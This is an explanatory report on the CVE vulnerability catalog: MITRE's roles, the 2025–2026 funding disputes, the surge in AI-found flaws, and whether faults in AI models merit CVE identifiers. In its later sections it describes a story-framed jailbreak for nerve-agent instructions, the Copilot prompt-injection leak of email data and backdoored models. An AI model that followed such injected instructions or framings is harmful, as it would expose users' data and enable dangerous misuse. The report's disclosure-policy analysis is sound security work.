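# MITRE, the CVE program and the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities

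## How the CVE program works and what MITRE does in it

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalog of security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw has a unique number, the CVE identifier, and a short published entry, the CVE Record. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the federal government, has run the catalog since 1999 and now does so under contract to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). That contract nearly lapsed in April 2025, and people have argued since about who should run and fund the program. They also disagree about whether a fault in an AI model belongs in a catalog built for ordinary software.

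### A common name for each flaw

In the late 1990s, a company might use a scanner to check its machines for known weaknesses and an intrusion detection system to watch network traffic for attacks. The two products came from different vendors, and each vendor had its own names for flaws. If both products raised an alarm, someone had to work out whether they had found the same flaw. The CVE Program was created because there was no common naming convention and comparing the output of different tools took an enormous amount of labor, according to notes from its 25th-anniversary workshop (CVE Program, 2024). Steve Christey Coley and David Mann came up with a shared list, in which each record had an identifier, a brief description and a reference to an outside source. The list had 321 entries in 1999 and now has more than 300,000, according to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026).

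A CVE identifier contains a year followed by a serial number, as in CVE-2024-43573, which identifies a bug in Microsoft Windows. Readers can learn little about the flaw from either. The year may be when someone disclosed the flaw, published the record or just reserved the number, so it doesn't reliably indicate the flaw's age.

The identifier also doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is. A CVE Record doesn't have to include a severity score, and the score is optional on MITRE's own request form. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a hospital's servers gets the same kind of number as one that crashes a hobbyist's music player. This is easy to get wrong. When KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, asked the executive Matt Tait what the CVE lists provide, his answer began with a standardized way to describe a defect's severity. The number lets people confirm that they are talking about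 the same flaw, and it is mostly other people who rank the flaw's severity later.

### From report to patch

In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) followed one small bug through the CVE system. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free tool for transferring data whose code library has roughly thirty billion installations. The bug concerned certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. A "wildcard" certificate for `*.example.com` covers the names under that domain. Some builds of curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for the malformed name `.example.com`, which has nothing before the first dot. An attacker who controlled a site with the right certificate and got a program to use the malformed name could have fed that program false data.

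The finder reported the bug to curl's team through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform. Reporting to the supplier first, and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay, is called coordinated disclosure. The CVE program encourages this practice but leaves the details to each participant's own disclosure policy. The team fixed the bug on December 8, 2025, and then discussed whether it warranted an identifier.

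That decision was curl's to make because curl is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization authorized to assign identifiers and publish records within an agreed scope. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope best fits a flaw has the right of first refusal. That CNA is often the supplier but doesn't have to be. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, now gets all its identifiers through the CNA of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts the project.

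Since becoming a CNA, curl has published 57 vulnerabilities with identifiers. It decided not to assign one to this bug because DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses, does not allow a name with a leading dot. An attacker would normally have needed some access to the victim's machine to make the name work. Stenberg's team has a private category, "lower than LOW", for such bugs.

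Once a CNA decides to assign an identifier, it requests one from the program's servers and gets it at once. The identifier is then in the "reserved" state, which means the finder and the supplier can use it in their correspondence but the record has no public content yet. It can stay reserved for as long as the two sides need to prepare a fix. Once the CNA makes the flaw public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Identifiers sometimes appear in advisories while their records are still blank, and MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* has a form for reporting these cases. If the flaw never becomes public, the CNA must reject the identifier.

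The published record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect. It must also include the type or cause of the flaw (the CNA can add this later if it does not know yet), a description in English, and a link to at least one public source other than the record.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, then takes in CVE Records and adds a severity score from 0 to 10 and product names in a fixed, machine-readable format. This step is called enrichment, and for years most users relied on the NVD for it. Since April 2024 the program has pressed CNAs to supply severity scores and weakness types themselves, because a supplier knows its own product better than an outside analyst does. CISA adds its own data in a separate part of the record.

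The main weakness is the product names. When Microsoft retroactively added them to its records from 2020 onward, it found that the very few other CNAs that supplied them all used the standard differently. In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve CVE data. Experts who spoke to Starks (2026) for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* were skeptical of the plan, partly because it did not address software identifiers.

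Companies use CVE identifiers to find and patch vulnerable software. A scanner compares the products and versions on a company's machines with the affected versions in its database, and reports each match by CVE identifier. The patching team looks up that identifier in the supplier's advisory, finds the fixed version, and decides how soon to install it. If the product name is wrong, the scanner misses the machine. If one identifier covers two flaws with separate fixes, nobody can tell from the identifier which flaw is still unpatched. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for September 2 record a plan to require one flaw per identifier, which the rules had only recommended.

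All of this takes people's time, which was part of Stenberg's argument against assigning a CVE identifier to the leading-dot bug. Each new identifier for curl creates work for security teams around the world, and the curl project does none of that work. His point is fair, but he was judging his own product, and the person who found the bug did not accept it.

### When no CNA covers the product, or the CNA refuses

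Most software makers are not CNAs. A CNA of last resort covers their products, and for most of the world that is MITRE. Under the CVE Program's *Researcher Reservation Guidelines*, someone who finds a vulnerability should first try a CNA, then a third-party coordinator such as an emergency response team, and only then MITRE.

MITRE prefers that the supplier request the CVE ID, but it will accept a request from the finder if the supplier refuses to make one or does not answer. The applicant says what the flaw affects and what kind of flaw it is, and declares that they believe in good faith it is real and new. Before publishing, MITRE checks, as far as is practical, that there is reasonable evidence for the flaw and that the essential details are public. MITRE does not broker the disclosure, so the finder still has to contact the supplier and agree on a date.

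The resulting records are less detailed than those of a large supplier. MITRE says it works "breadth-first", covering many flaws with little detail on each, because scoring somebody else's product is slow and the flaws that reach it tend to be minor and in software with few users. In November 2026, MITRE also acknowledged that 87% of its recent records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It blamed an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. Measurements of how fast suppliers or attackers react will be wrong if they rely on those times.

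A case can also reach MITRE after a CNA refuses to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and the CNA refuses, or doesn't respond for 72 hours, a Root (an organization that recruits, trains and oversees CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must have someone assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

The curl dispute took more than four months to resolve. It reached curl on February 10, 2026. MITRE asked the team for its reasons, then asked again on May 28 and June 15, and Stenberg sent much the same reply each time. "This seems like a *great* system," he remarked. On June 24, MITRE agreed with curl that the bug was not a vulnerability and called its ruling final. MITRE handles such disputes in its general request queue, which may explain the delay.

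### Who decides what

Until 2016 MITRE wrote the records, and the CVE Board, a body of outside experts, only gave advice. Then the Board began directing the program and spreading the work among more CNAs. The CVE Foundation (2025) counts 23 CNAs in 2016 and 453 in 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports more than 530 by August 2026. The Foundation is a nonprofit that hopes to take over the program, so it has an interest in favoring the Board's account.

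The Board is at the top of the CVE Program. Below it are two Top-Level Roots, CISA and MITRE, each with its own tree of Roots and CNAs. CISA's tree has a single Root, for industrial control systems. The Roots in MITRE's tree are Google, Red Hat, the French company Thales, and the Spanish and Japanese response centers INCIBE and JPCERT/CC. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since joined them as a Root. By August 2026 ENISA had 20 CNAs under it, eight of which had moved from MITRE. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026) reported that ENISA wants to become a Top-Level Root itself, and that one of its officials hoped this would happen "in 2026 or early 2027".

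MITRE has five roles in this structure. The CVE Program's *MITRE Corporation* page lists three, and the other two follow from MITRE's Board seat and its contract.

| MITRE's role | Answers to | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | CVE Board | Runs the website, servers and forms; supports the Board and its working groups |
| Top-Level Root | CVE Board | Oversees the Roots and CNAs in its tree and settles their disputes |
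| CNA of last resort | MITRE's own Top-Level Root | Numbers flaws that no other CNA in the tree covers |
| Board member | The Board as a whole | Holds one seat |
| Contractor | CISA | Operates and modernizes the program for a fee |

The seat is one of 24 on the CVE Board, going by the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 19. CISA has three seats and NIST has one. Most of the others belong to independent experts or people from companies such as Microsoft, GitHub and Red Hat.

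As the Secretariat, MITRE administers the program's rules. The Board approves every change and exception to them, and only the Board can revoke a CNA's status. MITRE forwards proposals to the Board and records the results. However, a new CNA cannot start work until MITRE has given final approval to its scope. If the CNA objects, the dispute can go to the Board.

MITRE has much more power over individual flaws. As Top-Level Root it makes the final decision on disputes in its tree, and as CNA of last resort it chooses which pending requests to handle first. In urgent cases a Top-Level Root may ask the Secretariat to correct a record that a CNA has neglected. MITRE holds both roles in the larger of the two trees, so there it would be making the request to itself. The curl ruling, in which MITRE sided with the CNA, shows no sign of abuse, but a finder who loses a dispute at MITRE cannot appeal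 further.

### CVE, the NVD and CWE

People often confuse CVE with the NVD, a NIST database that starts from records CNAs have already published. The NVD does not assign CVE identifiers, so if NIST fell behind, CNAs would keep issuing identifiers, but without NIST's scores. Speakers at the 2024 workshop cited trouble at the NVD as one reason for CNAs to supply their own data.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is MITRE's catalog of the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. CWE-319, for example, is sending sensitive information unencrypted, and CVE-2020-29380 is one instance of that mistake in particular products. Programmers read CWE to learn what to avoid, while people defending a network need the CVE list. CWE groups flaws by type, so it is closer than CVE to the Dewey Decimal System, which groups books by subject, although Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has compared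 CVE to Dewey. A CVE identifier is more like an ISBN, because it refers to a specific flaw.

### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

Two quite different things go by the name of "AI vulnerabilities", and the arguments about them have little in common.

A flaw in AI may be a model flaw, which lies in the trained model itself, or a system flaw, which lies in the software around it. Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent, but the model gives them when a user asks for them in the form of a bedtime story. This is a model flaw. No line of code is wrong, and there may be no way to fix the flaw without more training. An example of a system flaw is an office assistant that runs whatever text its model produces as a command on the company's server, so that anyone who can influence the text can control the server. The model may be working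 exactly as its developer intended, and an engineer can fix the fault in the ordinary way, by adding a check on the text before anything runs it.

The other is a flaw that AI finds in any kind of software. Suppose a model reads the source code of an old image library and finds that an oversized picture makes the library write past the end of its memory. The library contains no AI, and a person could have found the same bug. A CNA would give it the same sort of identifier and record whoever found it. AI changes how many such reports there are and who sends them. In 2026 the program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status so that they could assign identifiers to flaws their models find in certain software. A model can also find a system flaw in another company's AI product, and that flaw belongs in both categories.

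## Who should run and pay for the program

On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum wrote to the CVE Board that MITRE's contract to run the program would expire the next day. The letter leaked, and MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but that no new records would appear after April 16. Scanners could still have matched old flaws, but new ones would have had no common identifier. Barsoum expected national databases, security products and incident response to suffer. CSO (2026) reported that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had reserved blocks of identifiers in case the numbering system faltered.

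Late that night, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, to March 2026. It told the public only on Wednesday morning, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. By then, several Board members had launched the CVE Foundation to take over the program. Federal spending records showed an award of about $40 million for the project in the previous year.

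CISA has since blamed contract administration. One of its officials said a "broad internal contracting review" had briefly delayed the renewal, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the CISA branch that oversees CVE, said "Funding has never been an issue," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

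CISA's account that the money was there is hard to reconcile with MITRE's statement of April 16, 2025, that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the program going. The Secretary of Homeland Security had also promised to re-examine CISA's spending, and CISA had already ended several contracts or let them lapse, so the review may have been about saving money. If CISA's account is right, the program came within hours of stopping even though it had funding, which is also worrying. People close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been left unsettled until the last minute before.

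### An agency, a foundation or a federation

CISA wants to remain the program's sponsor, with MITRE as operator. In September 2025, Nick Andersen, then the agency's head of cybersecurity, argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that everyone must be able to use and trust the list, and that a public agency answers to citizens while a private owner would have conflicts of interest. CISA also has its own reason to keep paying. Without CVE identifiers, it could not maintain its published catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Despite the alarm in 2025, the program kept running without a break.

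Andersen's warning that private entities put shareholder value ahead of national security doesn't apply to a nonprofit foundation, which has no shareholders. MITRE is also a private nonprofit. His worry about "industry capture" is stronger, because a foundation that depended on software companies' donations would be assigning CVE IDs to flaws in its donors' products.

The CVE Foundation's founders argue that so many countries and companies depend on CVE that no single government should be able to switch it off, even by accident. Kent Landfield, one of the foundation's officers, called the program "too important to be vulnerable itself" in a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*. The founders know the program well, since they were longtime Board members who had spent a year planning a move to a dedicated nonprofit. Their concern about neutrality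 is also reasonable, because a foreign supplier may not regard an American defense agency as neutral. However, the foundation had no named source of money at its launch.

A third approach is to share the work, or to build something alongside CVE. ENISA became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in November 2025. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads ENISA's vulnerability services, has described a federated program in which organizations in Europe, Japan and perhaps elsewhere look after the CNAs near them. Europe already has about a fifth of the CNAs. ENISA also runs the European Vulnerability Database, but that database relies on CVE identifiers.

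ENISA's role is less of a safeguard than it may seem, because CNAs under a European Root still get their CVE numbers from servers that MITRE runs under its contract with the US government. If the contract lapsed, ENISA could go on training and advising its CNAs, but somebody would have to replace the servers.

Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center has tried to remove that dependence. Its Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) lets organizations number flaws without a central authority, and its identifiers are compatible with existing CVE entries. No single funder can stop it. However, the more freely organizations issue their own numbers, the more easily one flaw can get two of them, which CVE exists to prevent. According to the CVE Program's minutes, CISA's representative made a similar point to the Board in September 2025, saying that a fragmented system would not serve the community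 well.

### One government's money

The second funding deadline feared for March 2026 never came. By January 21, CISA and MITRE had made enough progress on a new arrangement that the Board was told there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond it. In March, CSO reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE had moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a Board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the program used to compete for whatever money was left over. He called the new arrangement "a huge change", and the Foundation began to reconsider its plans.

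The protected budget line weakens the case for an urgent move to a foundation. It does less to address the longer-term worry, because the government is still the program's only funder and can remove the budget line. Outsiders cannot check how strong the protection is. Someone close to the program described "a mystery contract with a mystery number". One Board member asked repeatedly to see the contract, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request had gone unanswered.

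The secrecy matters for control as well as money. Formally, the Board directs the program, but CSO describes it as largely advisory, with MITRE making the final operational decisions. When CISA's strategy paper called the Board advisory in 2025, a member objected. Tod Beardsley, who has sat on the Board since 2017 and used to work at CISA, seems closer to CSO's view. Writing for his employer, the security company runZero (2026), he said he was "desperate for some actual board authority" to make the operator update its website and demand better data.

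Congress considered a more durable arrangement in 2026. Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill that would have written CVE into federal law under CISA. It would have replaced the current 24-member Board with one of at most 15 members. CISA, NIST and the Top-Level Roots would have had permanent seats, and CISA's director would have appointed the other members, including at least five from the current Board. The director could have removed members only for specific causes such as neglect of duty.

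The money for the program would no longer have expired at the end of a fiscal year, although Congress would still have had to provide it. A clause that got little attention would also have let CISA accept voluntary contributions from abroad, so the program could have gained other funders while staying at CISA.

Beardsley liked much of the proposal, though he might have lost his seat under it. He mainly feared that an openly governmental CVE would push other countries to build their own systems and bring back the confusion of the 1990s. But he noted that foreign scientists work happily with NASA. Cerkovnik welcomed legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make it harder to adapt the program, for example to bring AI experts into its leadership.

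The amendment stalled for reasons mostly unrelated to CVE. It was in the first package of amendments, but the House voted down the rule for debating that package on June 30. A second rule allowed 320 amendments, and the House passed the defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Rules Committee had left the CVE amendment out of that package. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill, which did not mention CVE. As of August, the proposal could become law through this bill only if negotiators added it while reconciling the two versions.

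In the meantime, the arrangement depends on CISA, which has lost staff and by March 2026 had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Cerkovnik, who gave many of the public assurances about CVE, is also leaving.

CSO's source also said that some Europeans do not want to send technical data directly to a US-funded system, and that people had begun to discuss changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, to refer to an identifier that ENISA manages. ENISA itself says it remains committed to CVE. Changing the law would be a bigger break with CVE than anything ENISA has done so far, because it would give companies a legal reason to use a second identifier.

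### More than 100,000 records in a year

The CVE program published 48,171 records in 2025. In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast about 50,000 for the year, while Jerry Gamblin, an engineer who tracks CVE numbers, expected 70,135. FIRST later raised its forecast to roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The program had passed that number by mid-September. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by November 18. A day later, *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still gave a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year.

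If those counts are comparable, CNAs published around 500 records a day in the autumn, against an average of 132 a day in 2025.

AI is only one cause of the increase. The count was already running 27.9% above the previous year's by mid-April, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws without human help. More organizations had also become CNAs. But the timing of the later jump suggests that AI was a cause. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, found that the monthly number of flaws with high or critical severity scores had risen to more than 3.5 times the record from before the announcement. In June, 21 organizations reported about 1,500 such flaws, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026).

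The ratio is approximate because people revise severity scores after publication. Epoch AI later raised the old record from roughly 440 to roughly 490. It also cautioned that some of the increase may come from more people looking for bugs.

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of what its Claude models find in open-source software, and these counts show how much must happen after a finding before anyone is safer.

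| Stage | Count on November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Confirmed flaws sent to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Findings sent directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

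The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. They confirmed 94% of those, but they counted a bug as real even if someone had already reported it or its maintainer was unlikely to fix it. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, though they were getting faster. On May 22 there were 23,019 candidates and 97 patches, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The number of patches had since grown more than sixfold, while the number of candidates had grown by about two-thirds.

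These are a company's figures about its own product. VulnCheck found that an earlier version gave a headline number of 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger showed 202.

Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE identifiers by November, about 0.2% of the year's total, so the program has had a surge to deal with even without counting the candidates in Anthropic's queue. More of Anthropic's findings could still reach the catalog, because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory and some records are waiting for a disclosure date.

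### Where the work piles up

On July 30, 2026, the program held an online forum about AI-found vulnerabilities, and more than 700 people registered. Participants described duplicate reports, invented evidence and exhausted staff. The program's summary of their comments identifies triage, the sorting of real flaws from false ones, as the main bottleneck (CVE Program, 2026). The forum's polls were a trial run among people who chose to take part, so they are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common those problems are.

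Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a conference in August that the obvious "AI slop" of early 2026 had been replaced by mostly valid reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. She said the invalid ones were now so convincing that changing the code might take a maintainer less time than checking the report. GitHub had already published more than 7,000 identifiers that year.

In a talk to the forum called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system and that a longer list of names does not mean the world has become more dangerous. He said attackers use only a small fraction of the listed flaws. He is right about that, but someone still has to read a report before they can judge the flaw harmless.

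Changing CVE's sponsor would not give more time to the maintainers, suppliers and CNAs who do the hard work, most of whom CISA does not pay. Issuing 100,000 CVE numbers is easier, because CNAs get their numbers at once. Views differ on whether the program can handle the volume, but the disagreement is not really about MITRE's budget. Katie Noble, a Board member from Intel, said in August that she did not think the program could keep up. Cerkovnik said it would "find a way to scale".

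The exception is the CNA of last resort. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects and in components with no obvious CNA, often with incomplete technical details. Those cases go to MITRE or CISA, and CISA's vulnerability team was already handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. More Roots with their own staff could take some of this work, so ENISA's federated model looks better on capacity than on funding.

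The NVD has also cut back. In 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze and score every CVE Record and began choosing which ones to enrich, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Flashpoint sells security data and gains when people think the free data is poor, but NIST does have more to process, since submissions to the NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In August NIST asked the public how it should modernize the database (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). Until it does, a record that has no severity score or product name from its CNA is more likely to stay incomplete.

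CISA responded with its September plan, a framework for a "Quality Era" covering governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Critics mostly agreed with its aims. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, told Starks that he supported them as he did "the flag, motherhood and apple pie", but that nothing in the plan would fix the growing share of records without a machine-readable product name. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of the things it proposed to track but did not publish the figures. Without them, nobody will be able to tell whether quality has improved.

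The Board has been more concrete about enforcement. At its September 2 meeting, it asked for a formal process for handling CNAs that break the rules, which would start with a notice and retraining and could end in removal, according to the CVE Program's minutes.

### Letting AI companies number what their models find

The program's other response was to give OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status. That status covers other people's software and is separate from the two companies' authority to number flaws in their own products. The rules are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*.

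Suppose one of Anthropic's models finds the oversized-picture bug in the old image library. Anthropic first needs reproducible evidence, and a person has to validate the finding. Anthropic must also check for duplicates and determine whether the flaw matters in practice. It should not assign an identifier if untrusted pictures could reach the faulty code only in a setup that the library's maintainers do not support.

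Next, Anthropic looks up the maintainers in the program's list of partners. If they are a CNA, Anthropic cannot assign the number. A bug in curl, for instance, would still go to curl's team, which could decide that it was not a vulnerability. If the maintainers are not a CNA but their security policy names one, Anthropic has to work with that CNA unless the CNA's terms make this impossible.

Suppose the library has neither. Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainers, with a proposed fix if possible, and tells them they may get an identifier from any CNA. If no other CNA has assigned an identifier and published a record after 72 hours, Anthropic may do both. This gives the maintainers the first chance to arrange an identifier, but they don't have to patch the flaw within 72 hours. Anthropic must still follow a coordinated disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws and avoid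 exposing users to an unpatched flaw unnecessarily.

For small projects, this could save MITRE some work, since Anthropic would otherwise have to find another CNA or go to MITRE as the last resort. It could also add to the surge. Anthropic has let maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, but under the pilot any publicly disclosed flaw that meets the program's criteria should get an identifier, however minor.

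The pilot runs for six months. The program will then review the pilot's results and costs and may extend, change or end it. In August the Board confirmed that the two companies must follow the existing CNA rules, according to the CVE Program's minutes. It also asked a small group to look again at scope, duplicate findings and who gets credit when a model and a person find the same bug.

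## Whether flaws in AI models should get CVE identifiers

A memory bug that one of Anthropic's models finds in an image library is clearly the kind of flaw CVE was built to list. If the flaw is in the model itself, a CNA first has to decide whether it is a vulnerability.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered, as a thought experiment, what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE identifiers. The four researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT Coordination Center is a CNA. They asked about flaws in learning algorithms, which can turn up in any model trained with them, and in "model objects", meaning individual trained models. They left out ordinary bugs in machine-learning code, such as a buffer overflow in the TensorFlow library, because CVE already handled those.

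There was a precedent for giving a CVE identifier to a flaw in an algorithm rather than in a particular program. CVE-2004-2761 covers a weakness in MD5, a formula for computing a file's digital fingerprint. Academic researchers already knew of many attacks on machine learning but had no clear way to tell the people who run such systems, and Spring and colleagues thought shared identifiers might help. Identifiers also create obligations. When a US regulation requires federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD", where every entry must have a CVE identifier.

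### The test a CNA applies

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first covers an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as by leaking secrets, letting someone tamper with data or stopping a service. The second covers a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A flaw that makes an AI assistant leak a customer's files meets both. A flaw that lets a chatbot give forbidden chemistry advice doesn't obviously meet the first, so whether it qualifies for a CVE identifier depends on how a CNA interprets the second.

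The rules for applying the definition narrow it somewhat. CNAs should not count behavior that has no security impact as a vulnerability. They also should not count evasion of a detector, with exceptions such as a product failing to detect a specific pattern it explicitly claims to detect. General-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability, but a CNA may treat a product modified to be malicious as one. If a CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that the "Vulnerability-like" issue at least has a name.

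Version 4.0 of the CVE rules, which took effect in August 2024, added a ban on using the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier, and listed AI and machine learning among the examples. (CVE Program minutes from May 2025 announced a revision, 4.1.0.) The program's notes from its October 2024 workshop include the line "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The change affected cloud services first. Microsoft began publishing records for critical cloud flaws that it had already fixed and that customers could do nothing about.

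Since the change, a CNA can no longer reject a report just because the product is a language model, but it can still reject one if the model's behavior has no security impact.

### Whether to number the model, the application or neither

Spring later became a senior technical adviser at CISA. In August 2023 he and Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead, argued in a post on CISA's website that AI must be secure by design "like any software system", as MeriTalk reported. They told AI engineers to institute "vulnerability identifiers like" CVE IDs, wording that leaves room for a separate scheme modeled on CVE. They also wrote that because AI is software, models and the data they depend on belong in software bills of materials, which list a product's components.

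Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) makes a more definite case for extending CVE itself. The security company argues that new AI standards will be adopted fastest if they use existing infrastructure. It objects that the program covers vulnerabilities but not harmful artifacts, such as poisoned datasets and backdoored models (models secretly trained to misbehave when they meet a trigger). This slightly overstates the exclusion, because the rules let CNAs assign an identifier to a product that someone has made malicious. A poisoned dataset is harder to cover unless it counts as a product itself.

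NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in 2025, argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models. NVIDIA's AI security team would first ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. The team thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can extract information from it or find inputs that fool it. A CVE record would therefore only repeat that models are open to well-known kinds of attack.

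NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. NVIDIA would likewise assign the identifier to the software that exposes a model without controls. Its one exception is a deliberately backdoored model, because the poisoned weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are specific and can be tracked. Even then, it often prefers checking where the model came from.

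OpenAI (2025) adopted a similar distinction in a policy published on November 20. The company will generally assign CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or "policy bypasses", which it asks people to report through separate safety channels. It also generally won't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, which excludes much of what can go wrong with ChatGPT, even when the fault is in ordinary code.

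StackAware, a company that advises on AI risk, rejected CISA's suggestion in 2023. Its podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* called the idea "a pretty bad recommendation" because CVE is already noisy and AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The noise complaint is stronger now, with more than 100,000 records in 2026. Non-determinism is a weaker objection, because CNAs already assign identifiers to timing bugs in ordinary programs that appear on one run in a thousand. The rules call for reasonable evidence that a flaw exists, and a measured success rate over many attempts could be that evidence. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues from the same non-determinism that AI needs its own vulnerability database.

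### Five cases

Some file formats for trained models can carry program code as well as weights, so opening a stranger's model can be as risky as running a stranger's program. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, offered a restricted loading mode that was supposed to prevent this. CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw that let a malicious file run commands even in that mode. It easily passes the test because it gives an attacker control of a machine. It is a system flaw, and CISA and NVIDIA would both give it a CVE identifier.

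CVE-2025-32711 was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An outsider could send an email containing instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and disclose the user's private data. The flaw threatened confidentiality, and Microsoft assigned it an identifier. The cause was partly that the model followed the wrong instructions and partly that the application gave it both private data and a way to send that data out. Under OpenAI's policy on server-side flaws, the same flaw in ChatGPT would generally not get an identifier. The CVE rules allow both outcomes because much of their guidance on when to assign an identifier uses "should" rather than "must".

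A jailbreak that gets a chat model to give nerve-agent instructions as a bedtime story leaks no files and stops no service, so whether it qualifies for a CVE identifier depends on whether the developer's rules count as a security policy. The CVE AI Working Group's notes from October 2024 leave this open. A language model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy "could warrant" an identifier, but developers are generally not specific about what their models will not produce.

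In practice, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks. A Root could still overrule OpenAI on a jailbreak that is already public, but the finder would have trouble with NVIDIA's second question. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Amazon reported certain behaviors in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, then found the same ones in every frontier model it tested, including its own.

If someone adds a backdoor to a respected developer's model and passes it off as the original, a CNA may assign an identifier. Red Hat assigned CVE-2024-3094 in a similar case involving ordinary software in 2024, after someone planted a backdoor in xz, a compression tool common on Linux. If an attacker builds a harmful model and uploads it under a new name, it looks more like general-purpose malicious code, which the rules exclude. The rules also exclude flaws that researchers build in deliberately for teaching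 or experiments. Some backdoored models therefore qualify, although Palo Alto Networks was still describing them in January 2026 as something CVE leaves out.

CVE-2019-20634 is unusual because it covers an attack on a trained model. Proofpoint's email filter used a machine-learning model to score messages, and it exposed the scores. Researchers used them to build an imitation of the model and learned from it what kinds of email would score well. Today's rule on detectors would probably exclude evading the filter, though a CNA could still assign an identifier to the leak of the scores as a system flaw. The record dates from a time when the program did "not adhere to a strict definition of a vulnerability", according to the old rules quoted by Spring and colleagues. It is therefore weak evidence that such an attack would get an identifier now.

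### The CVE AI Working Group

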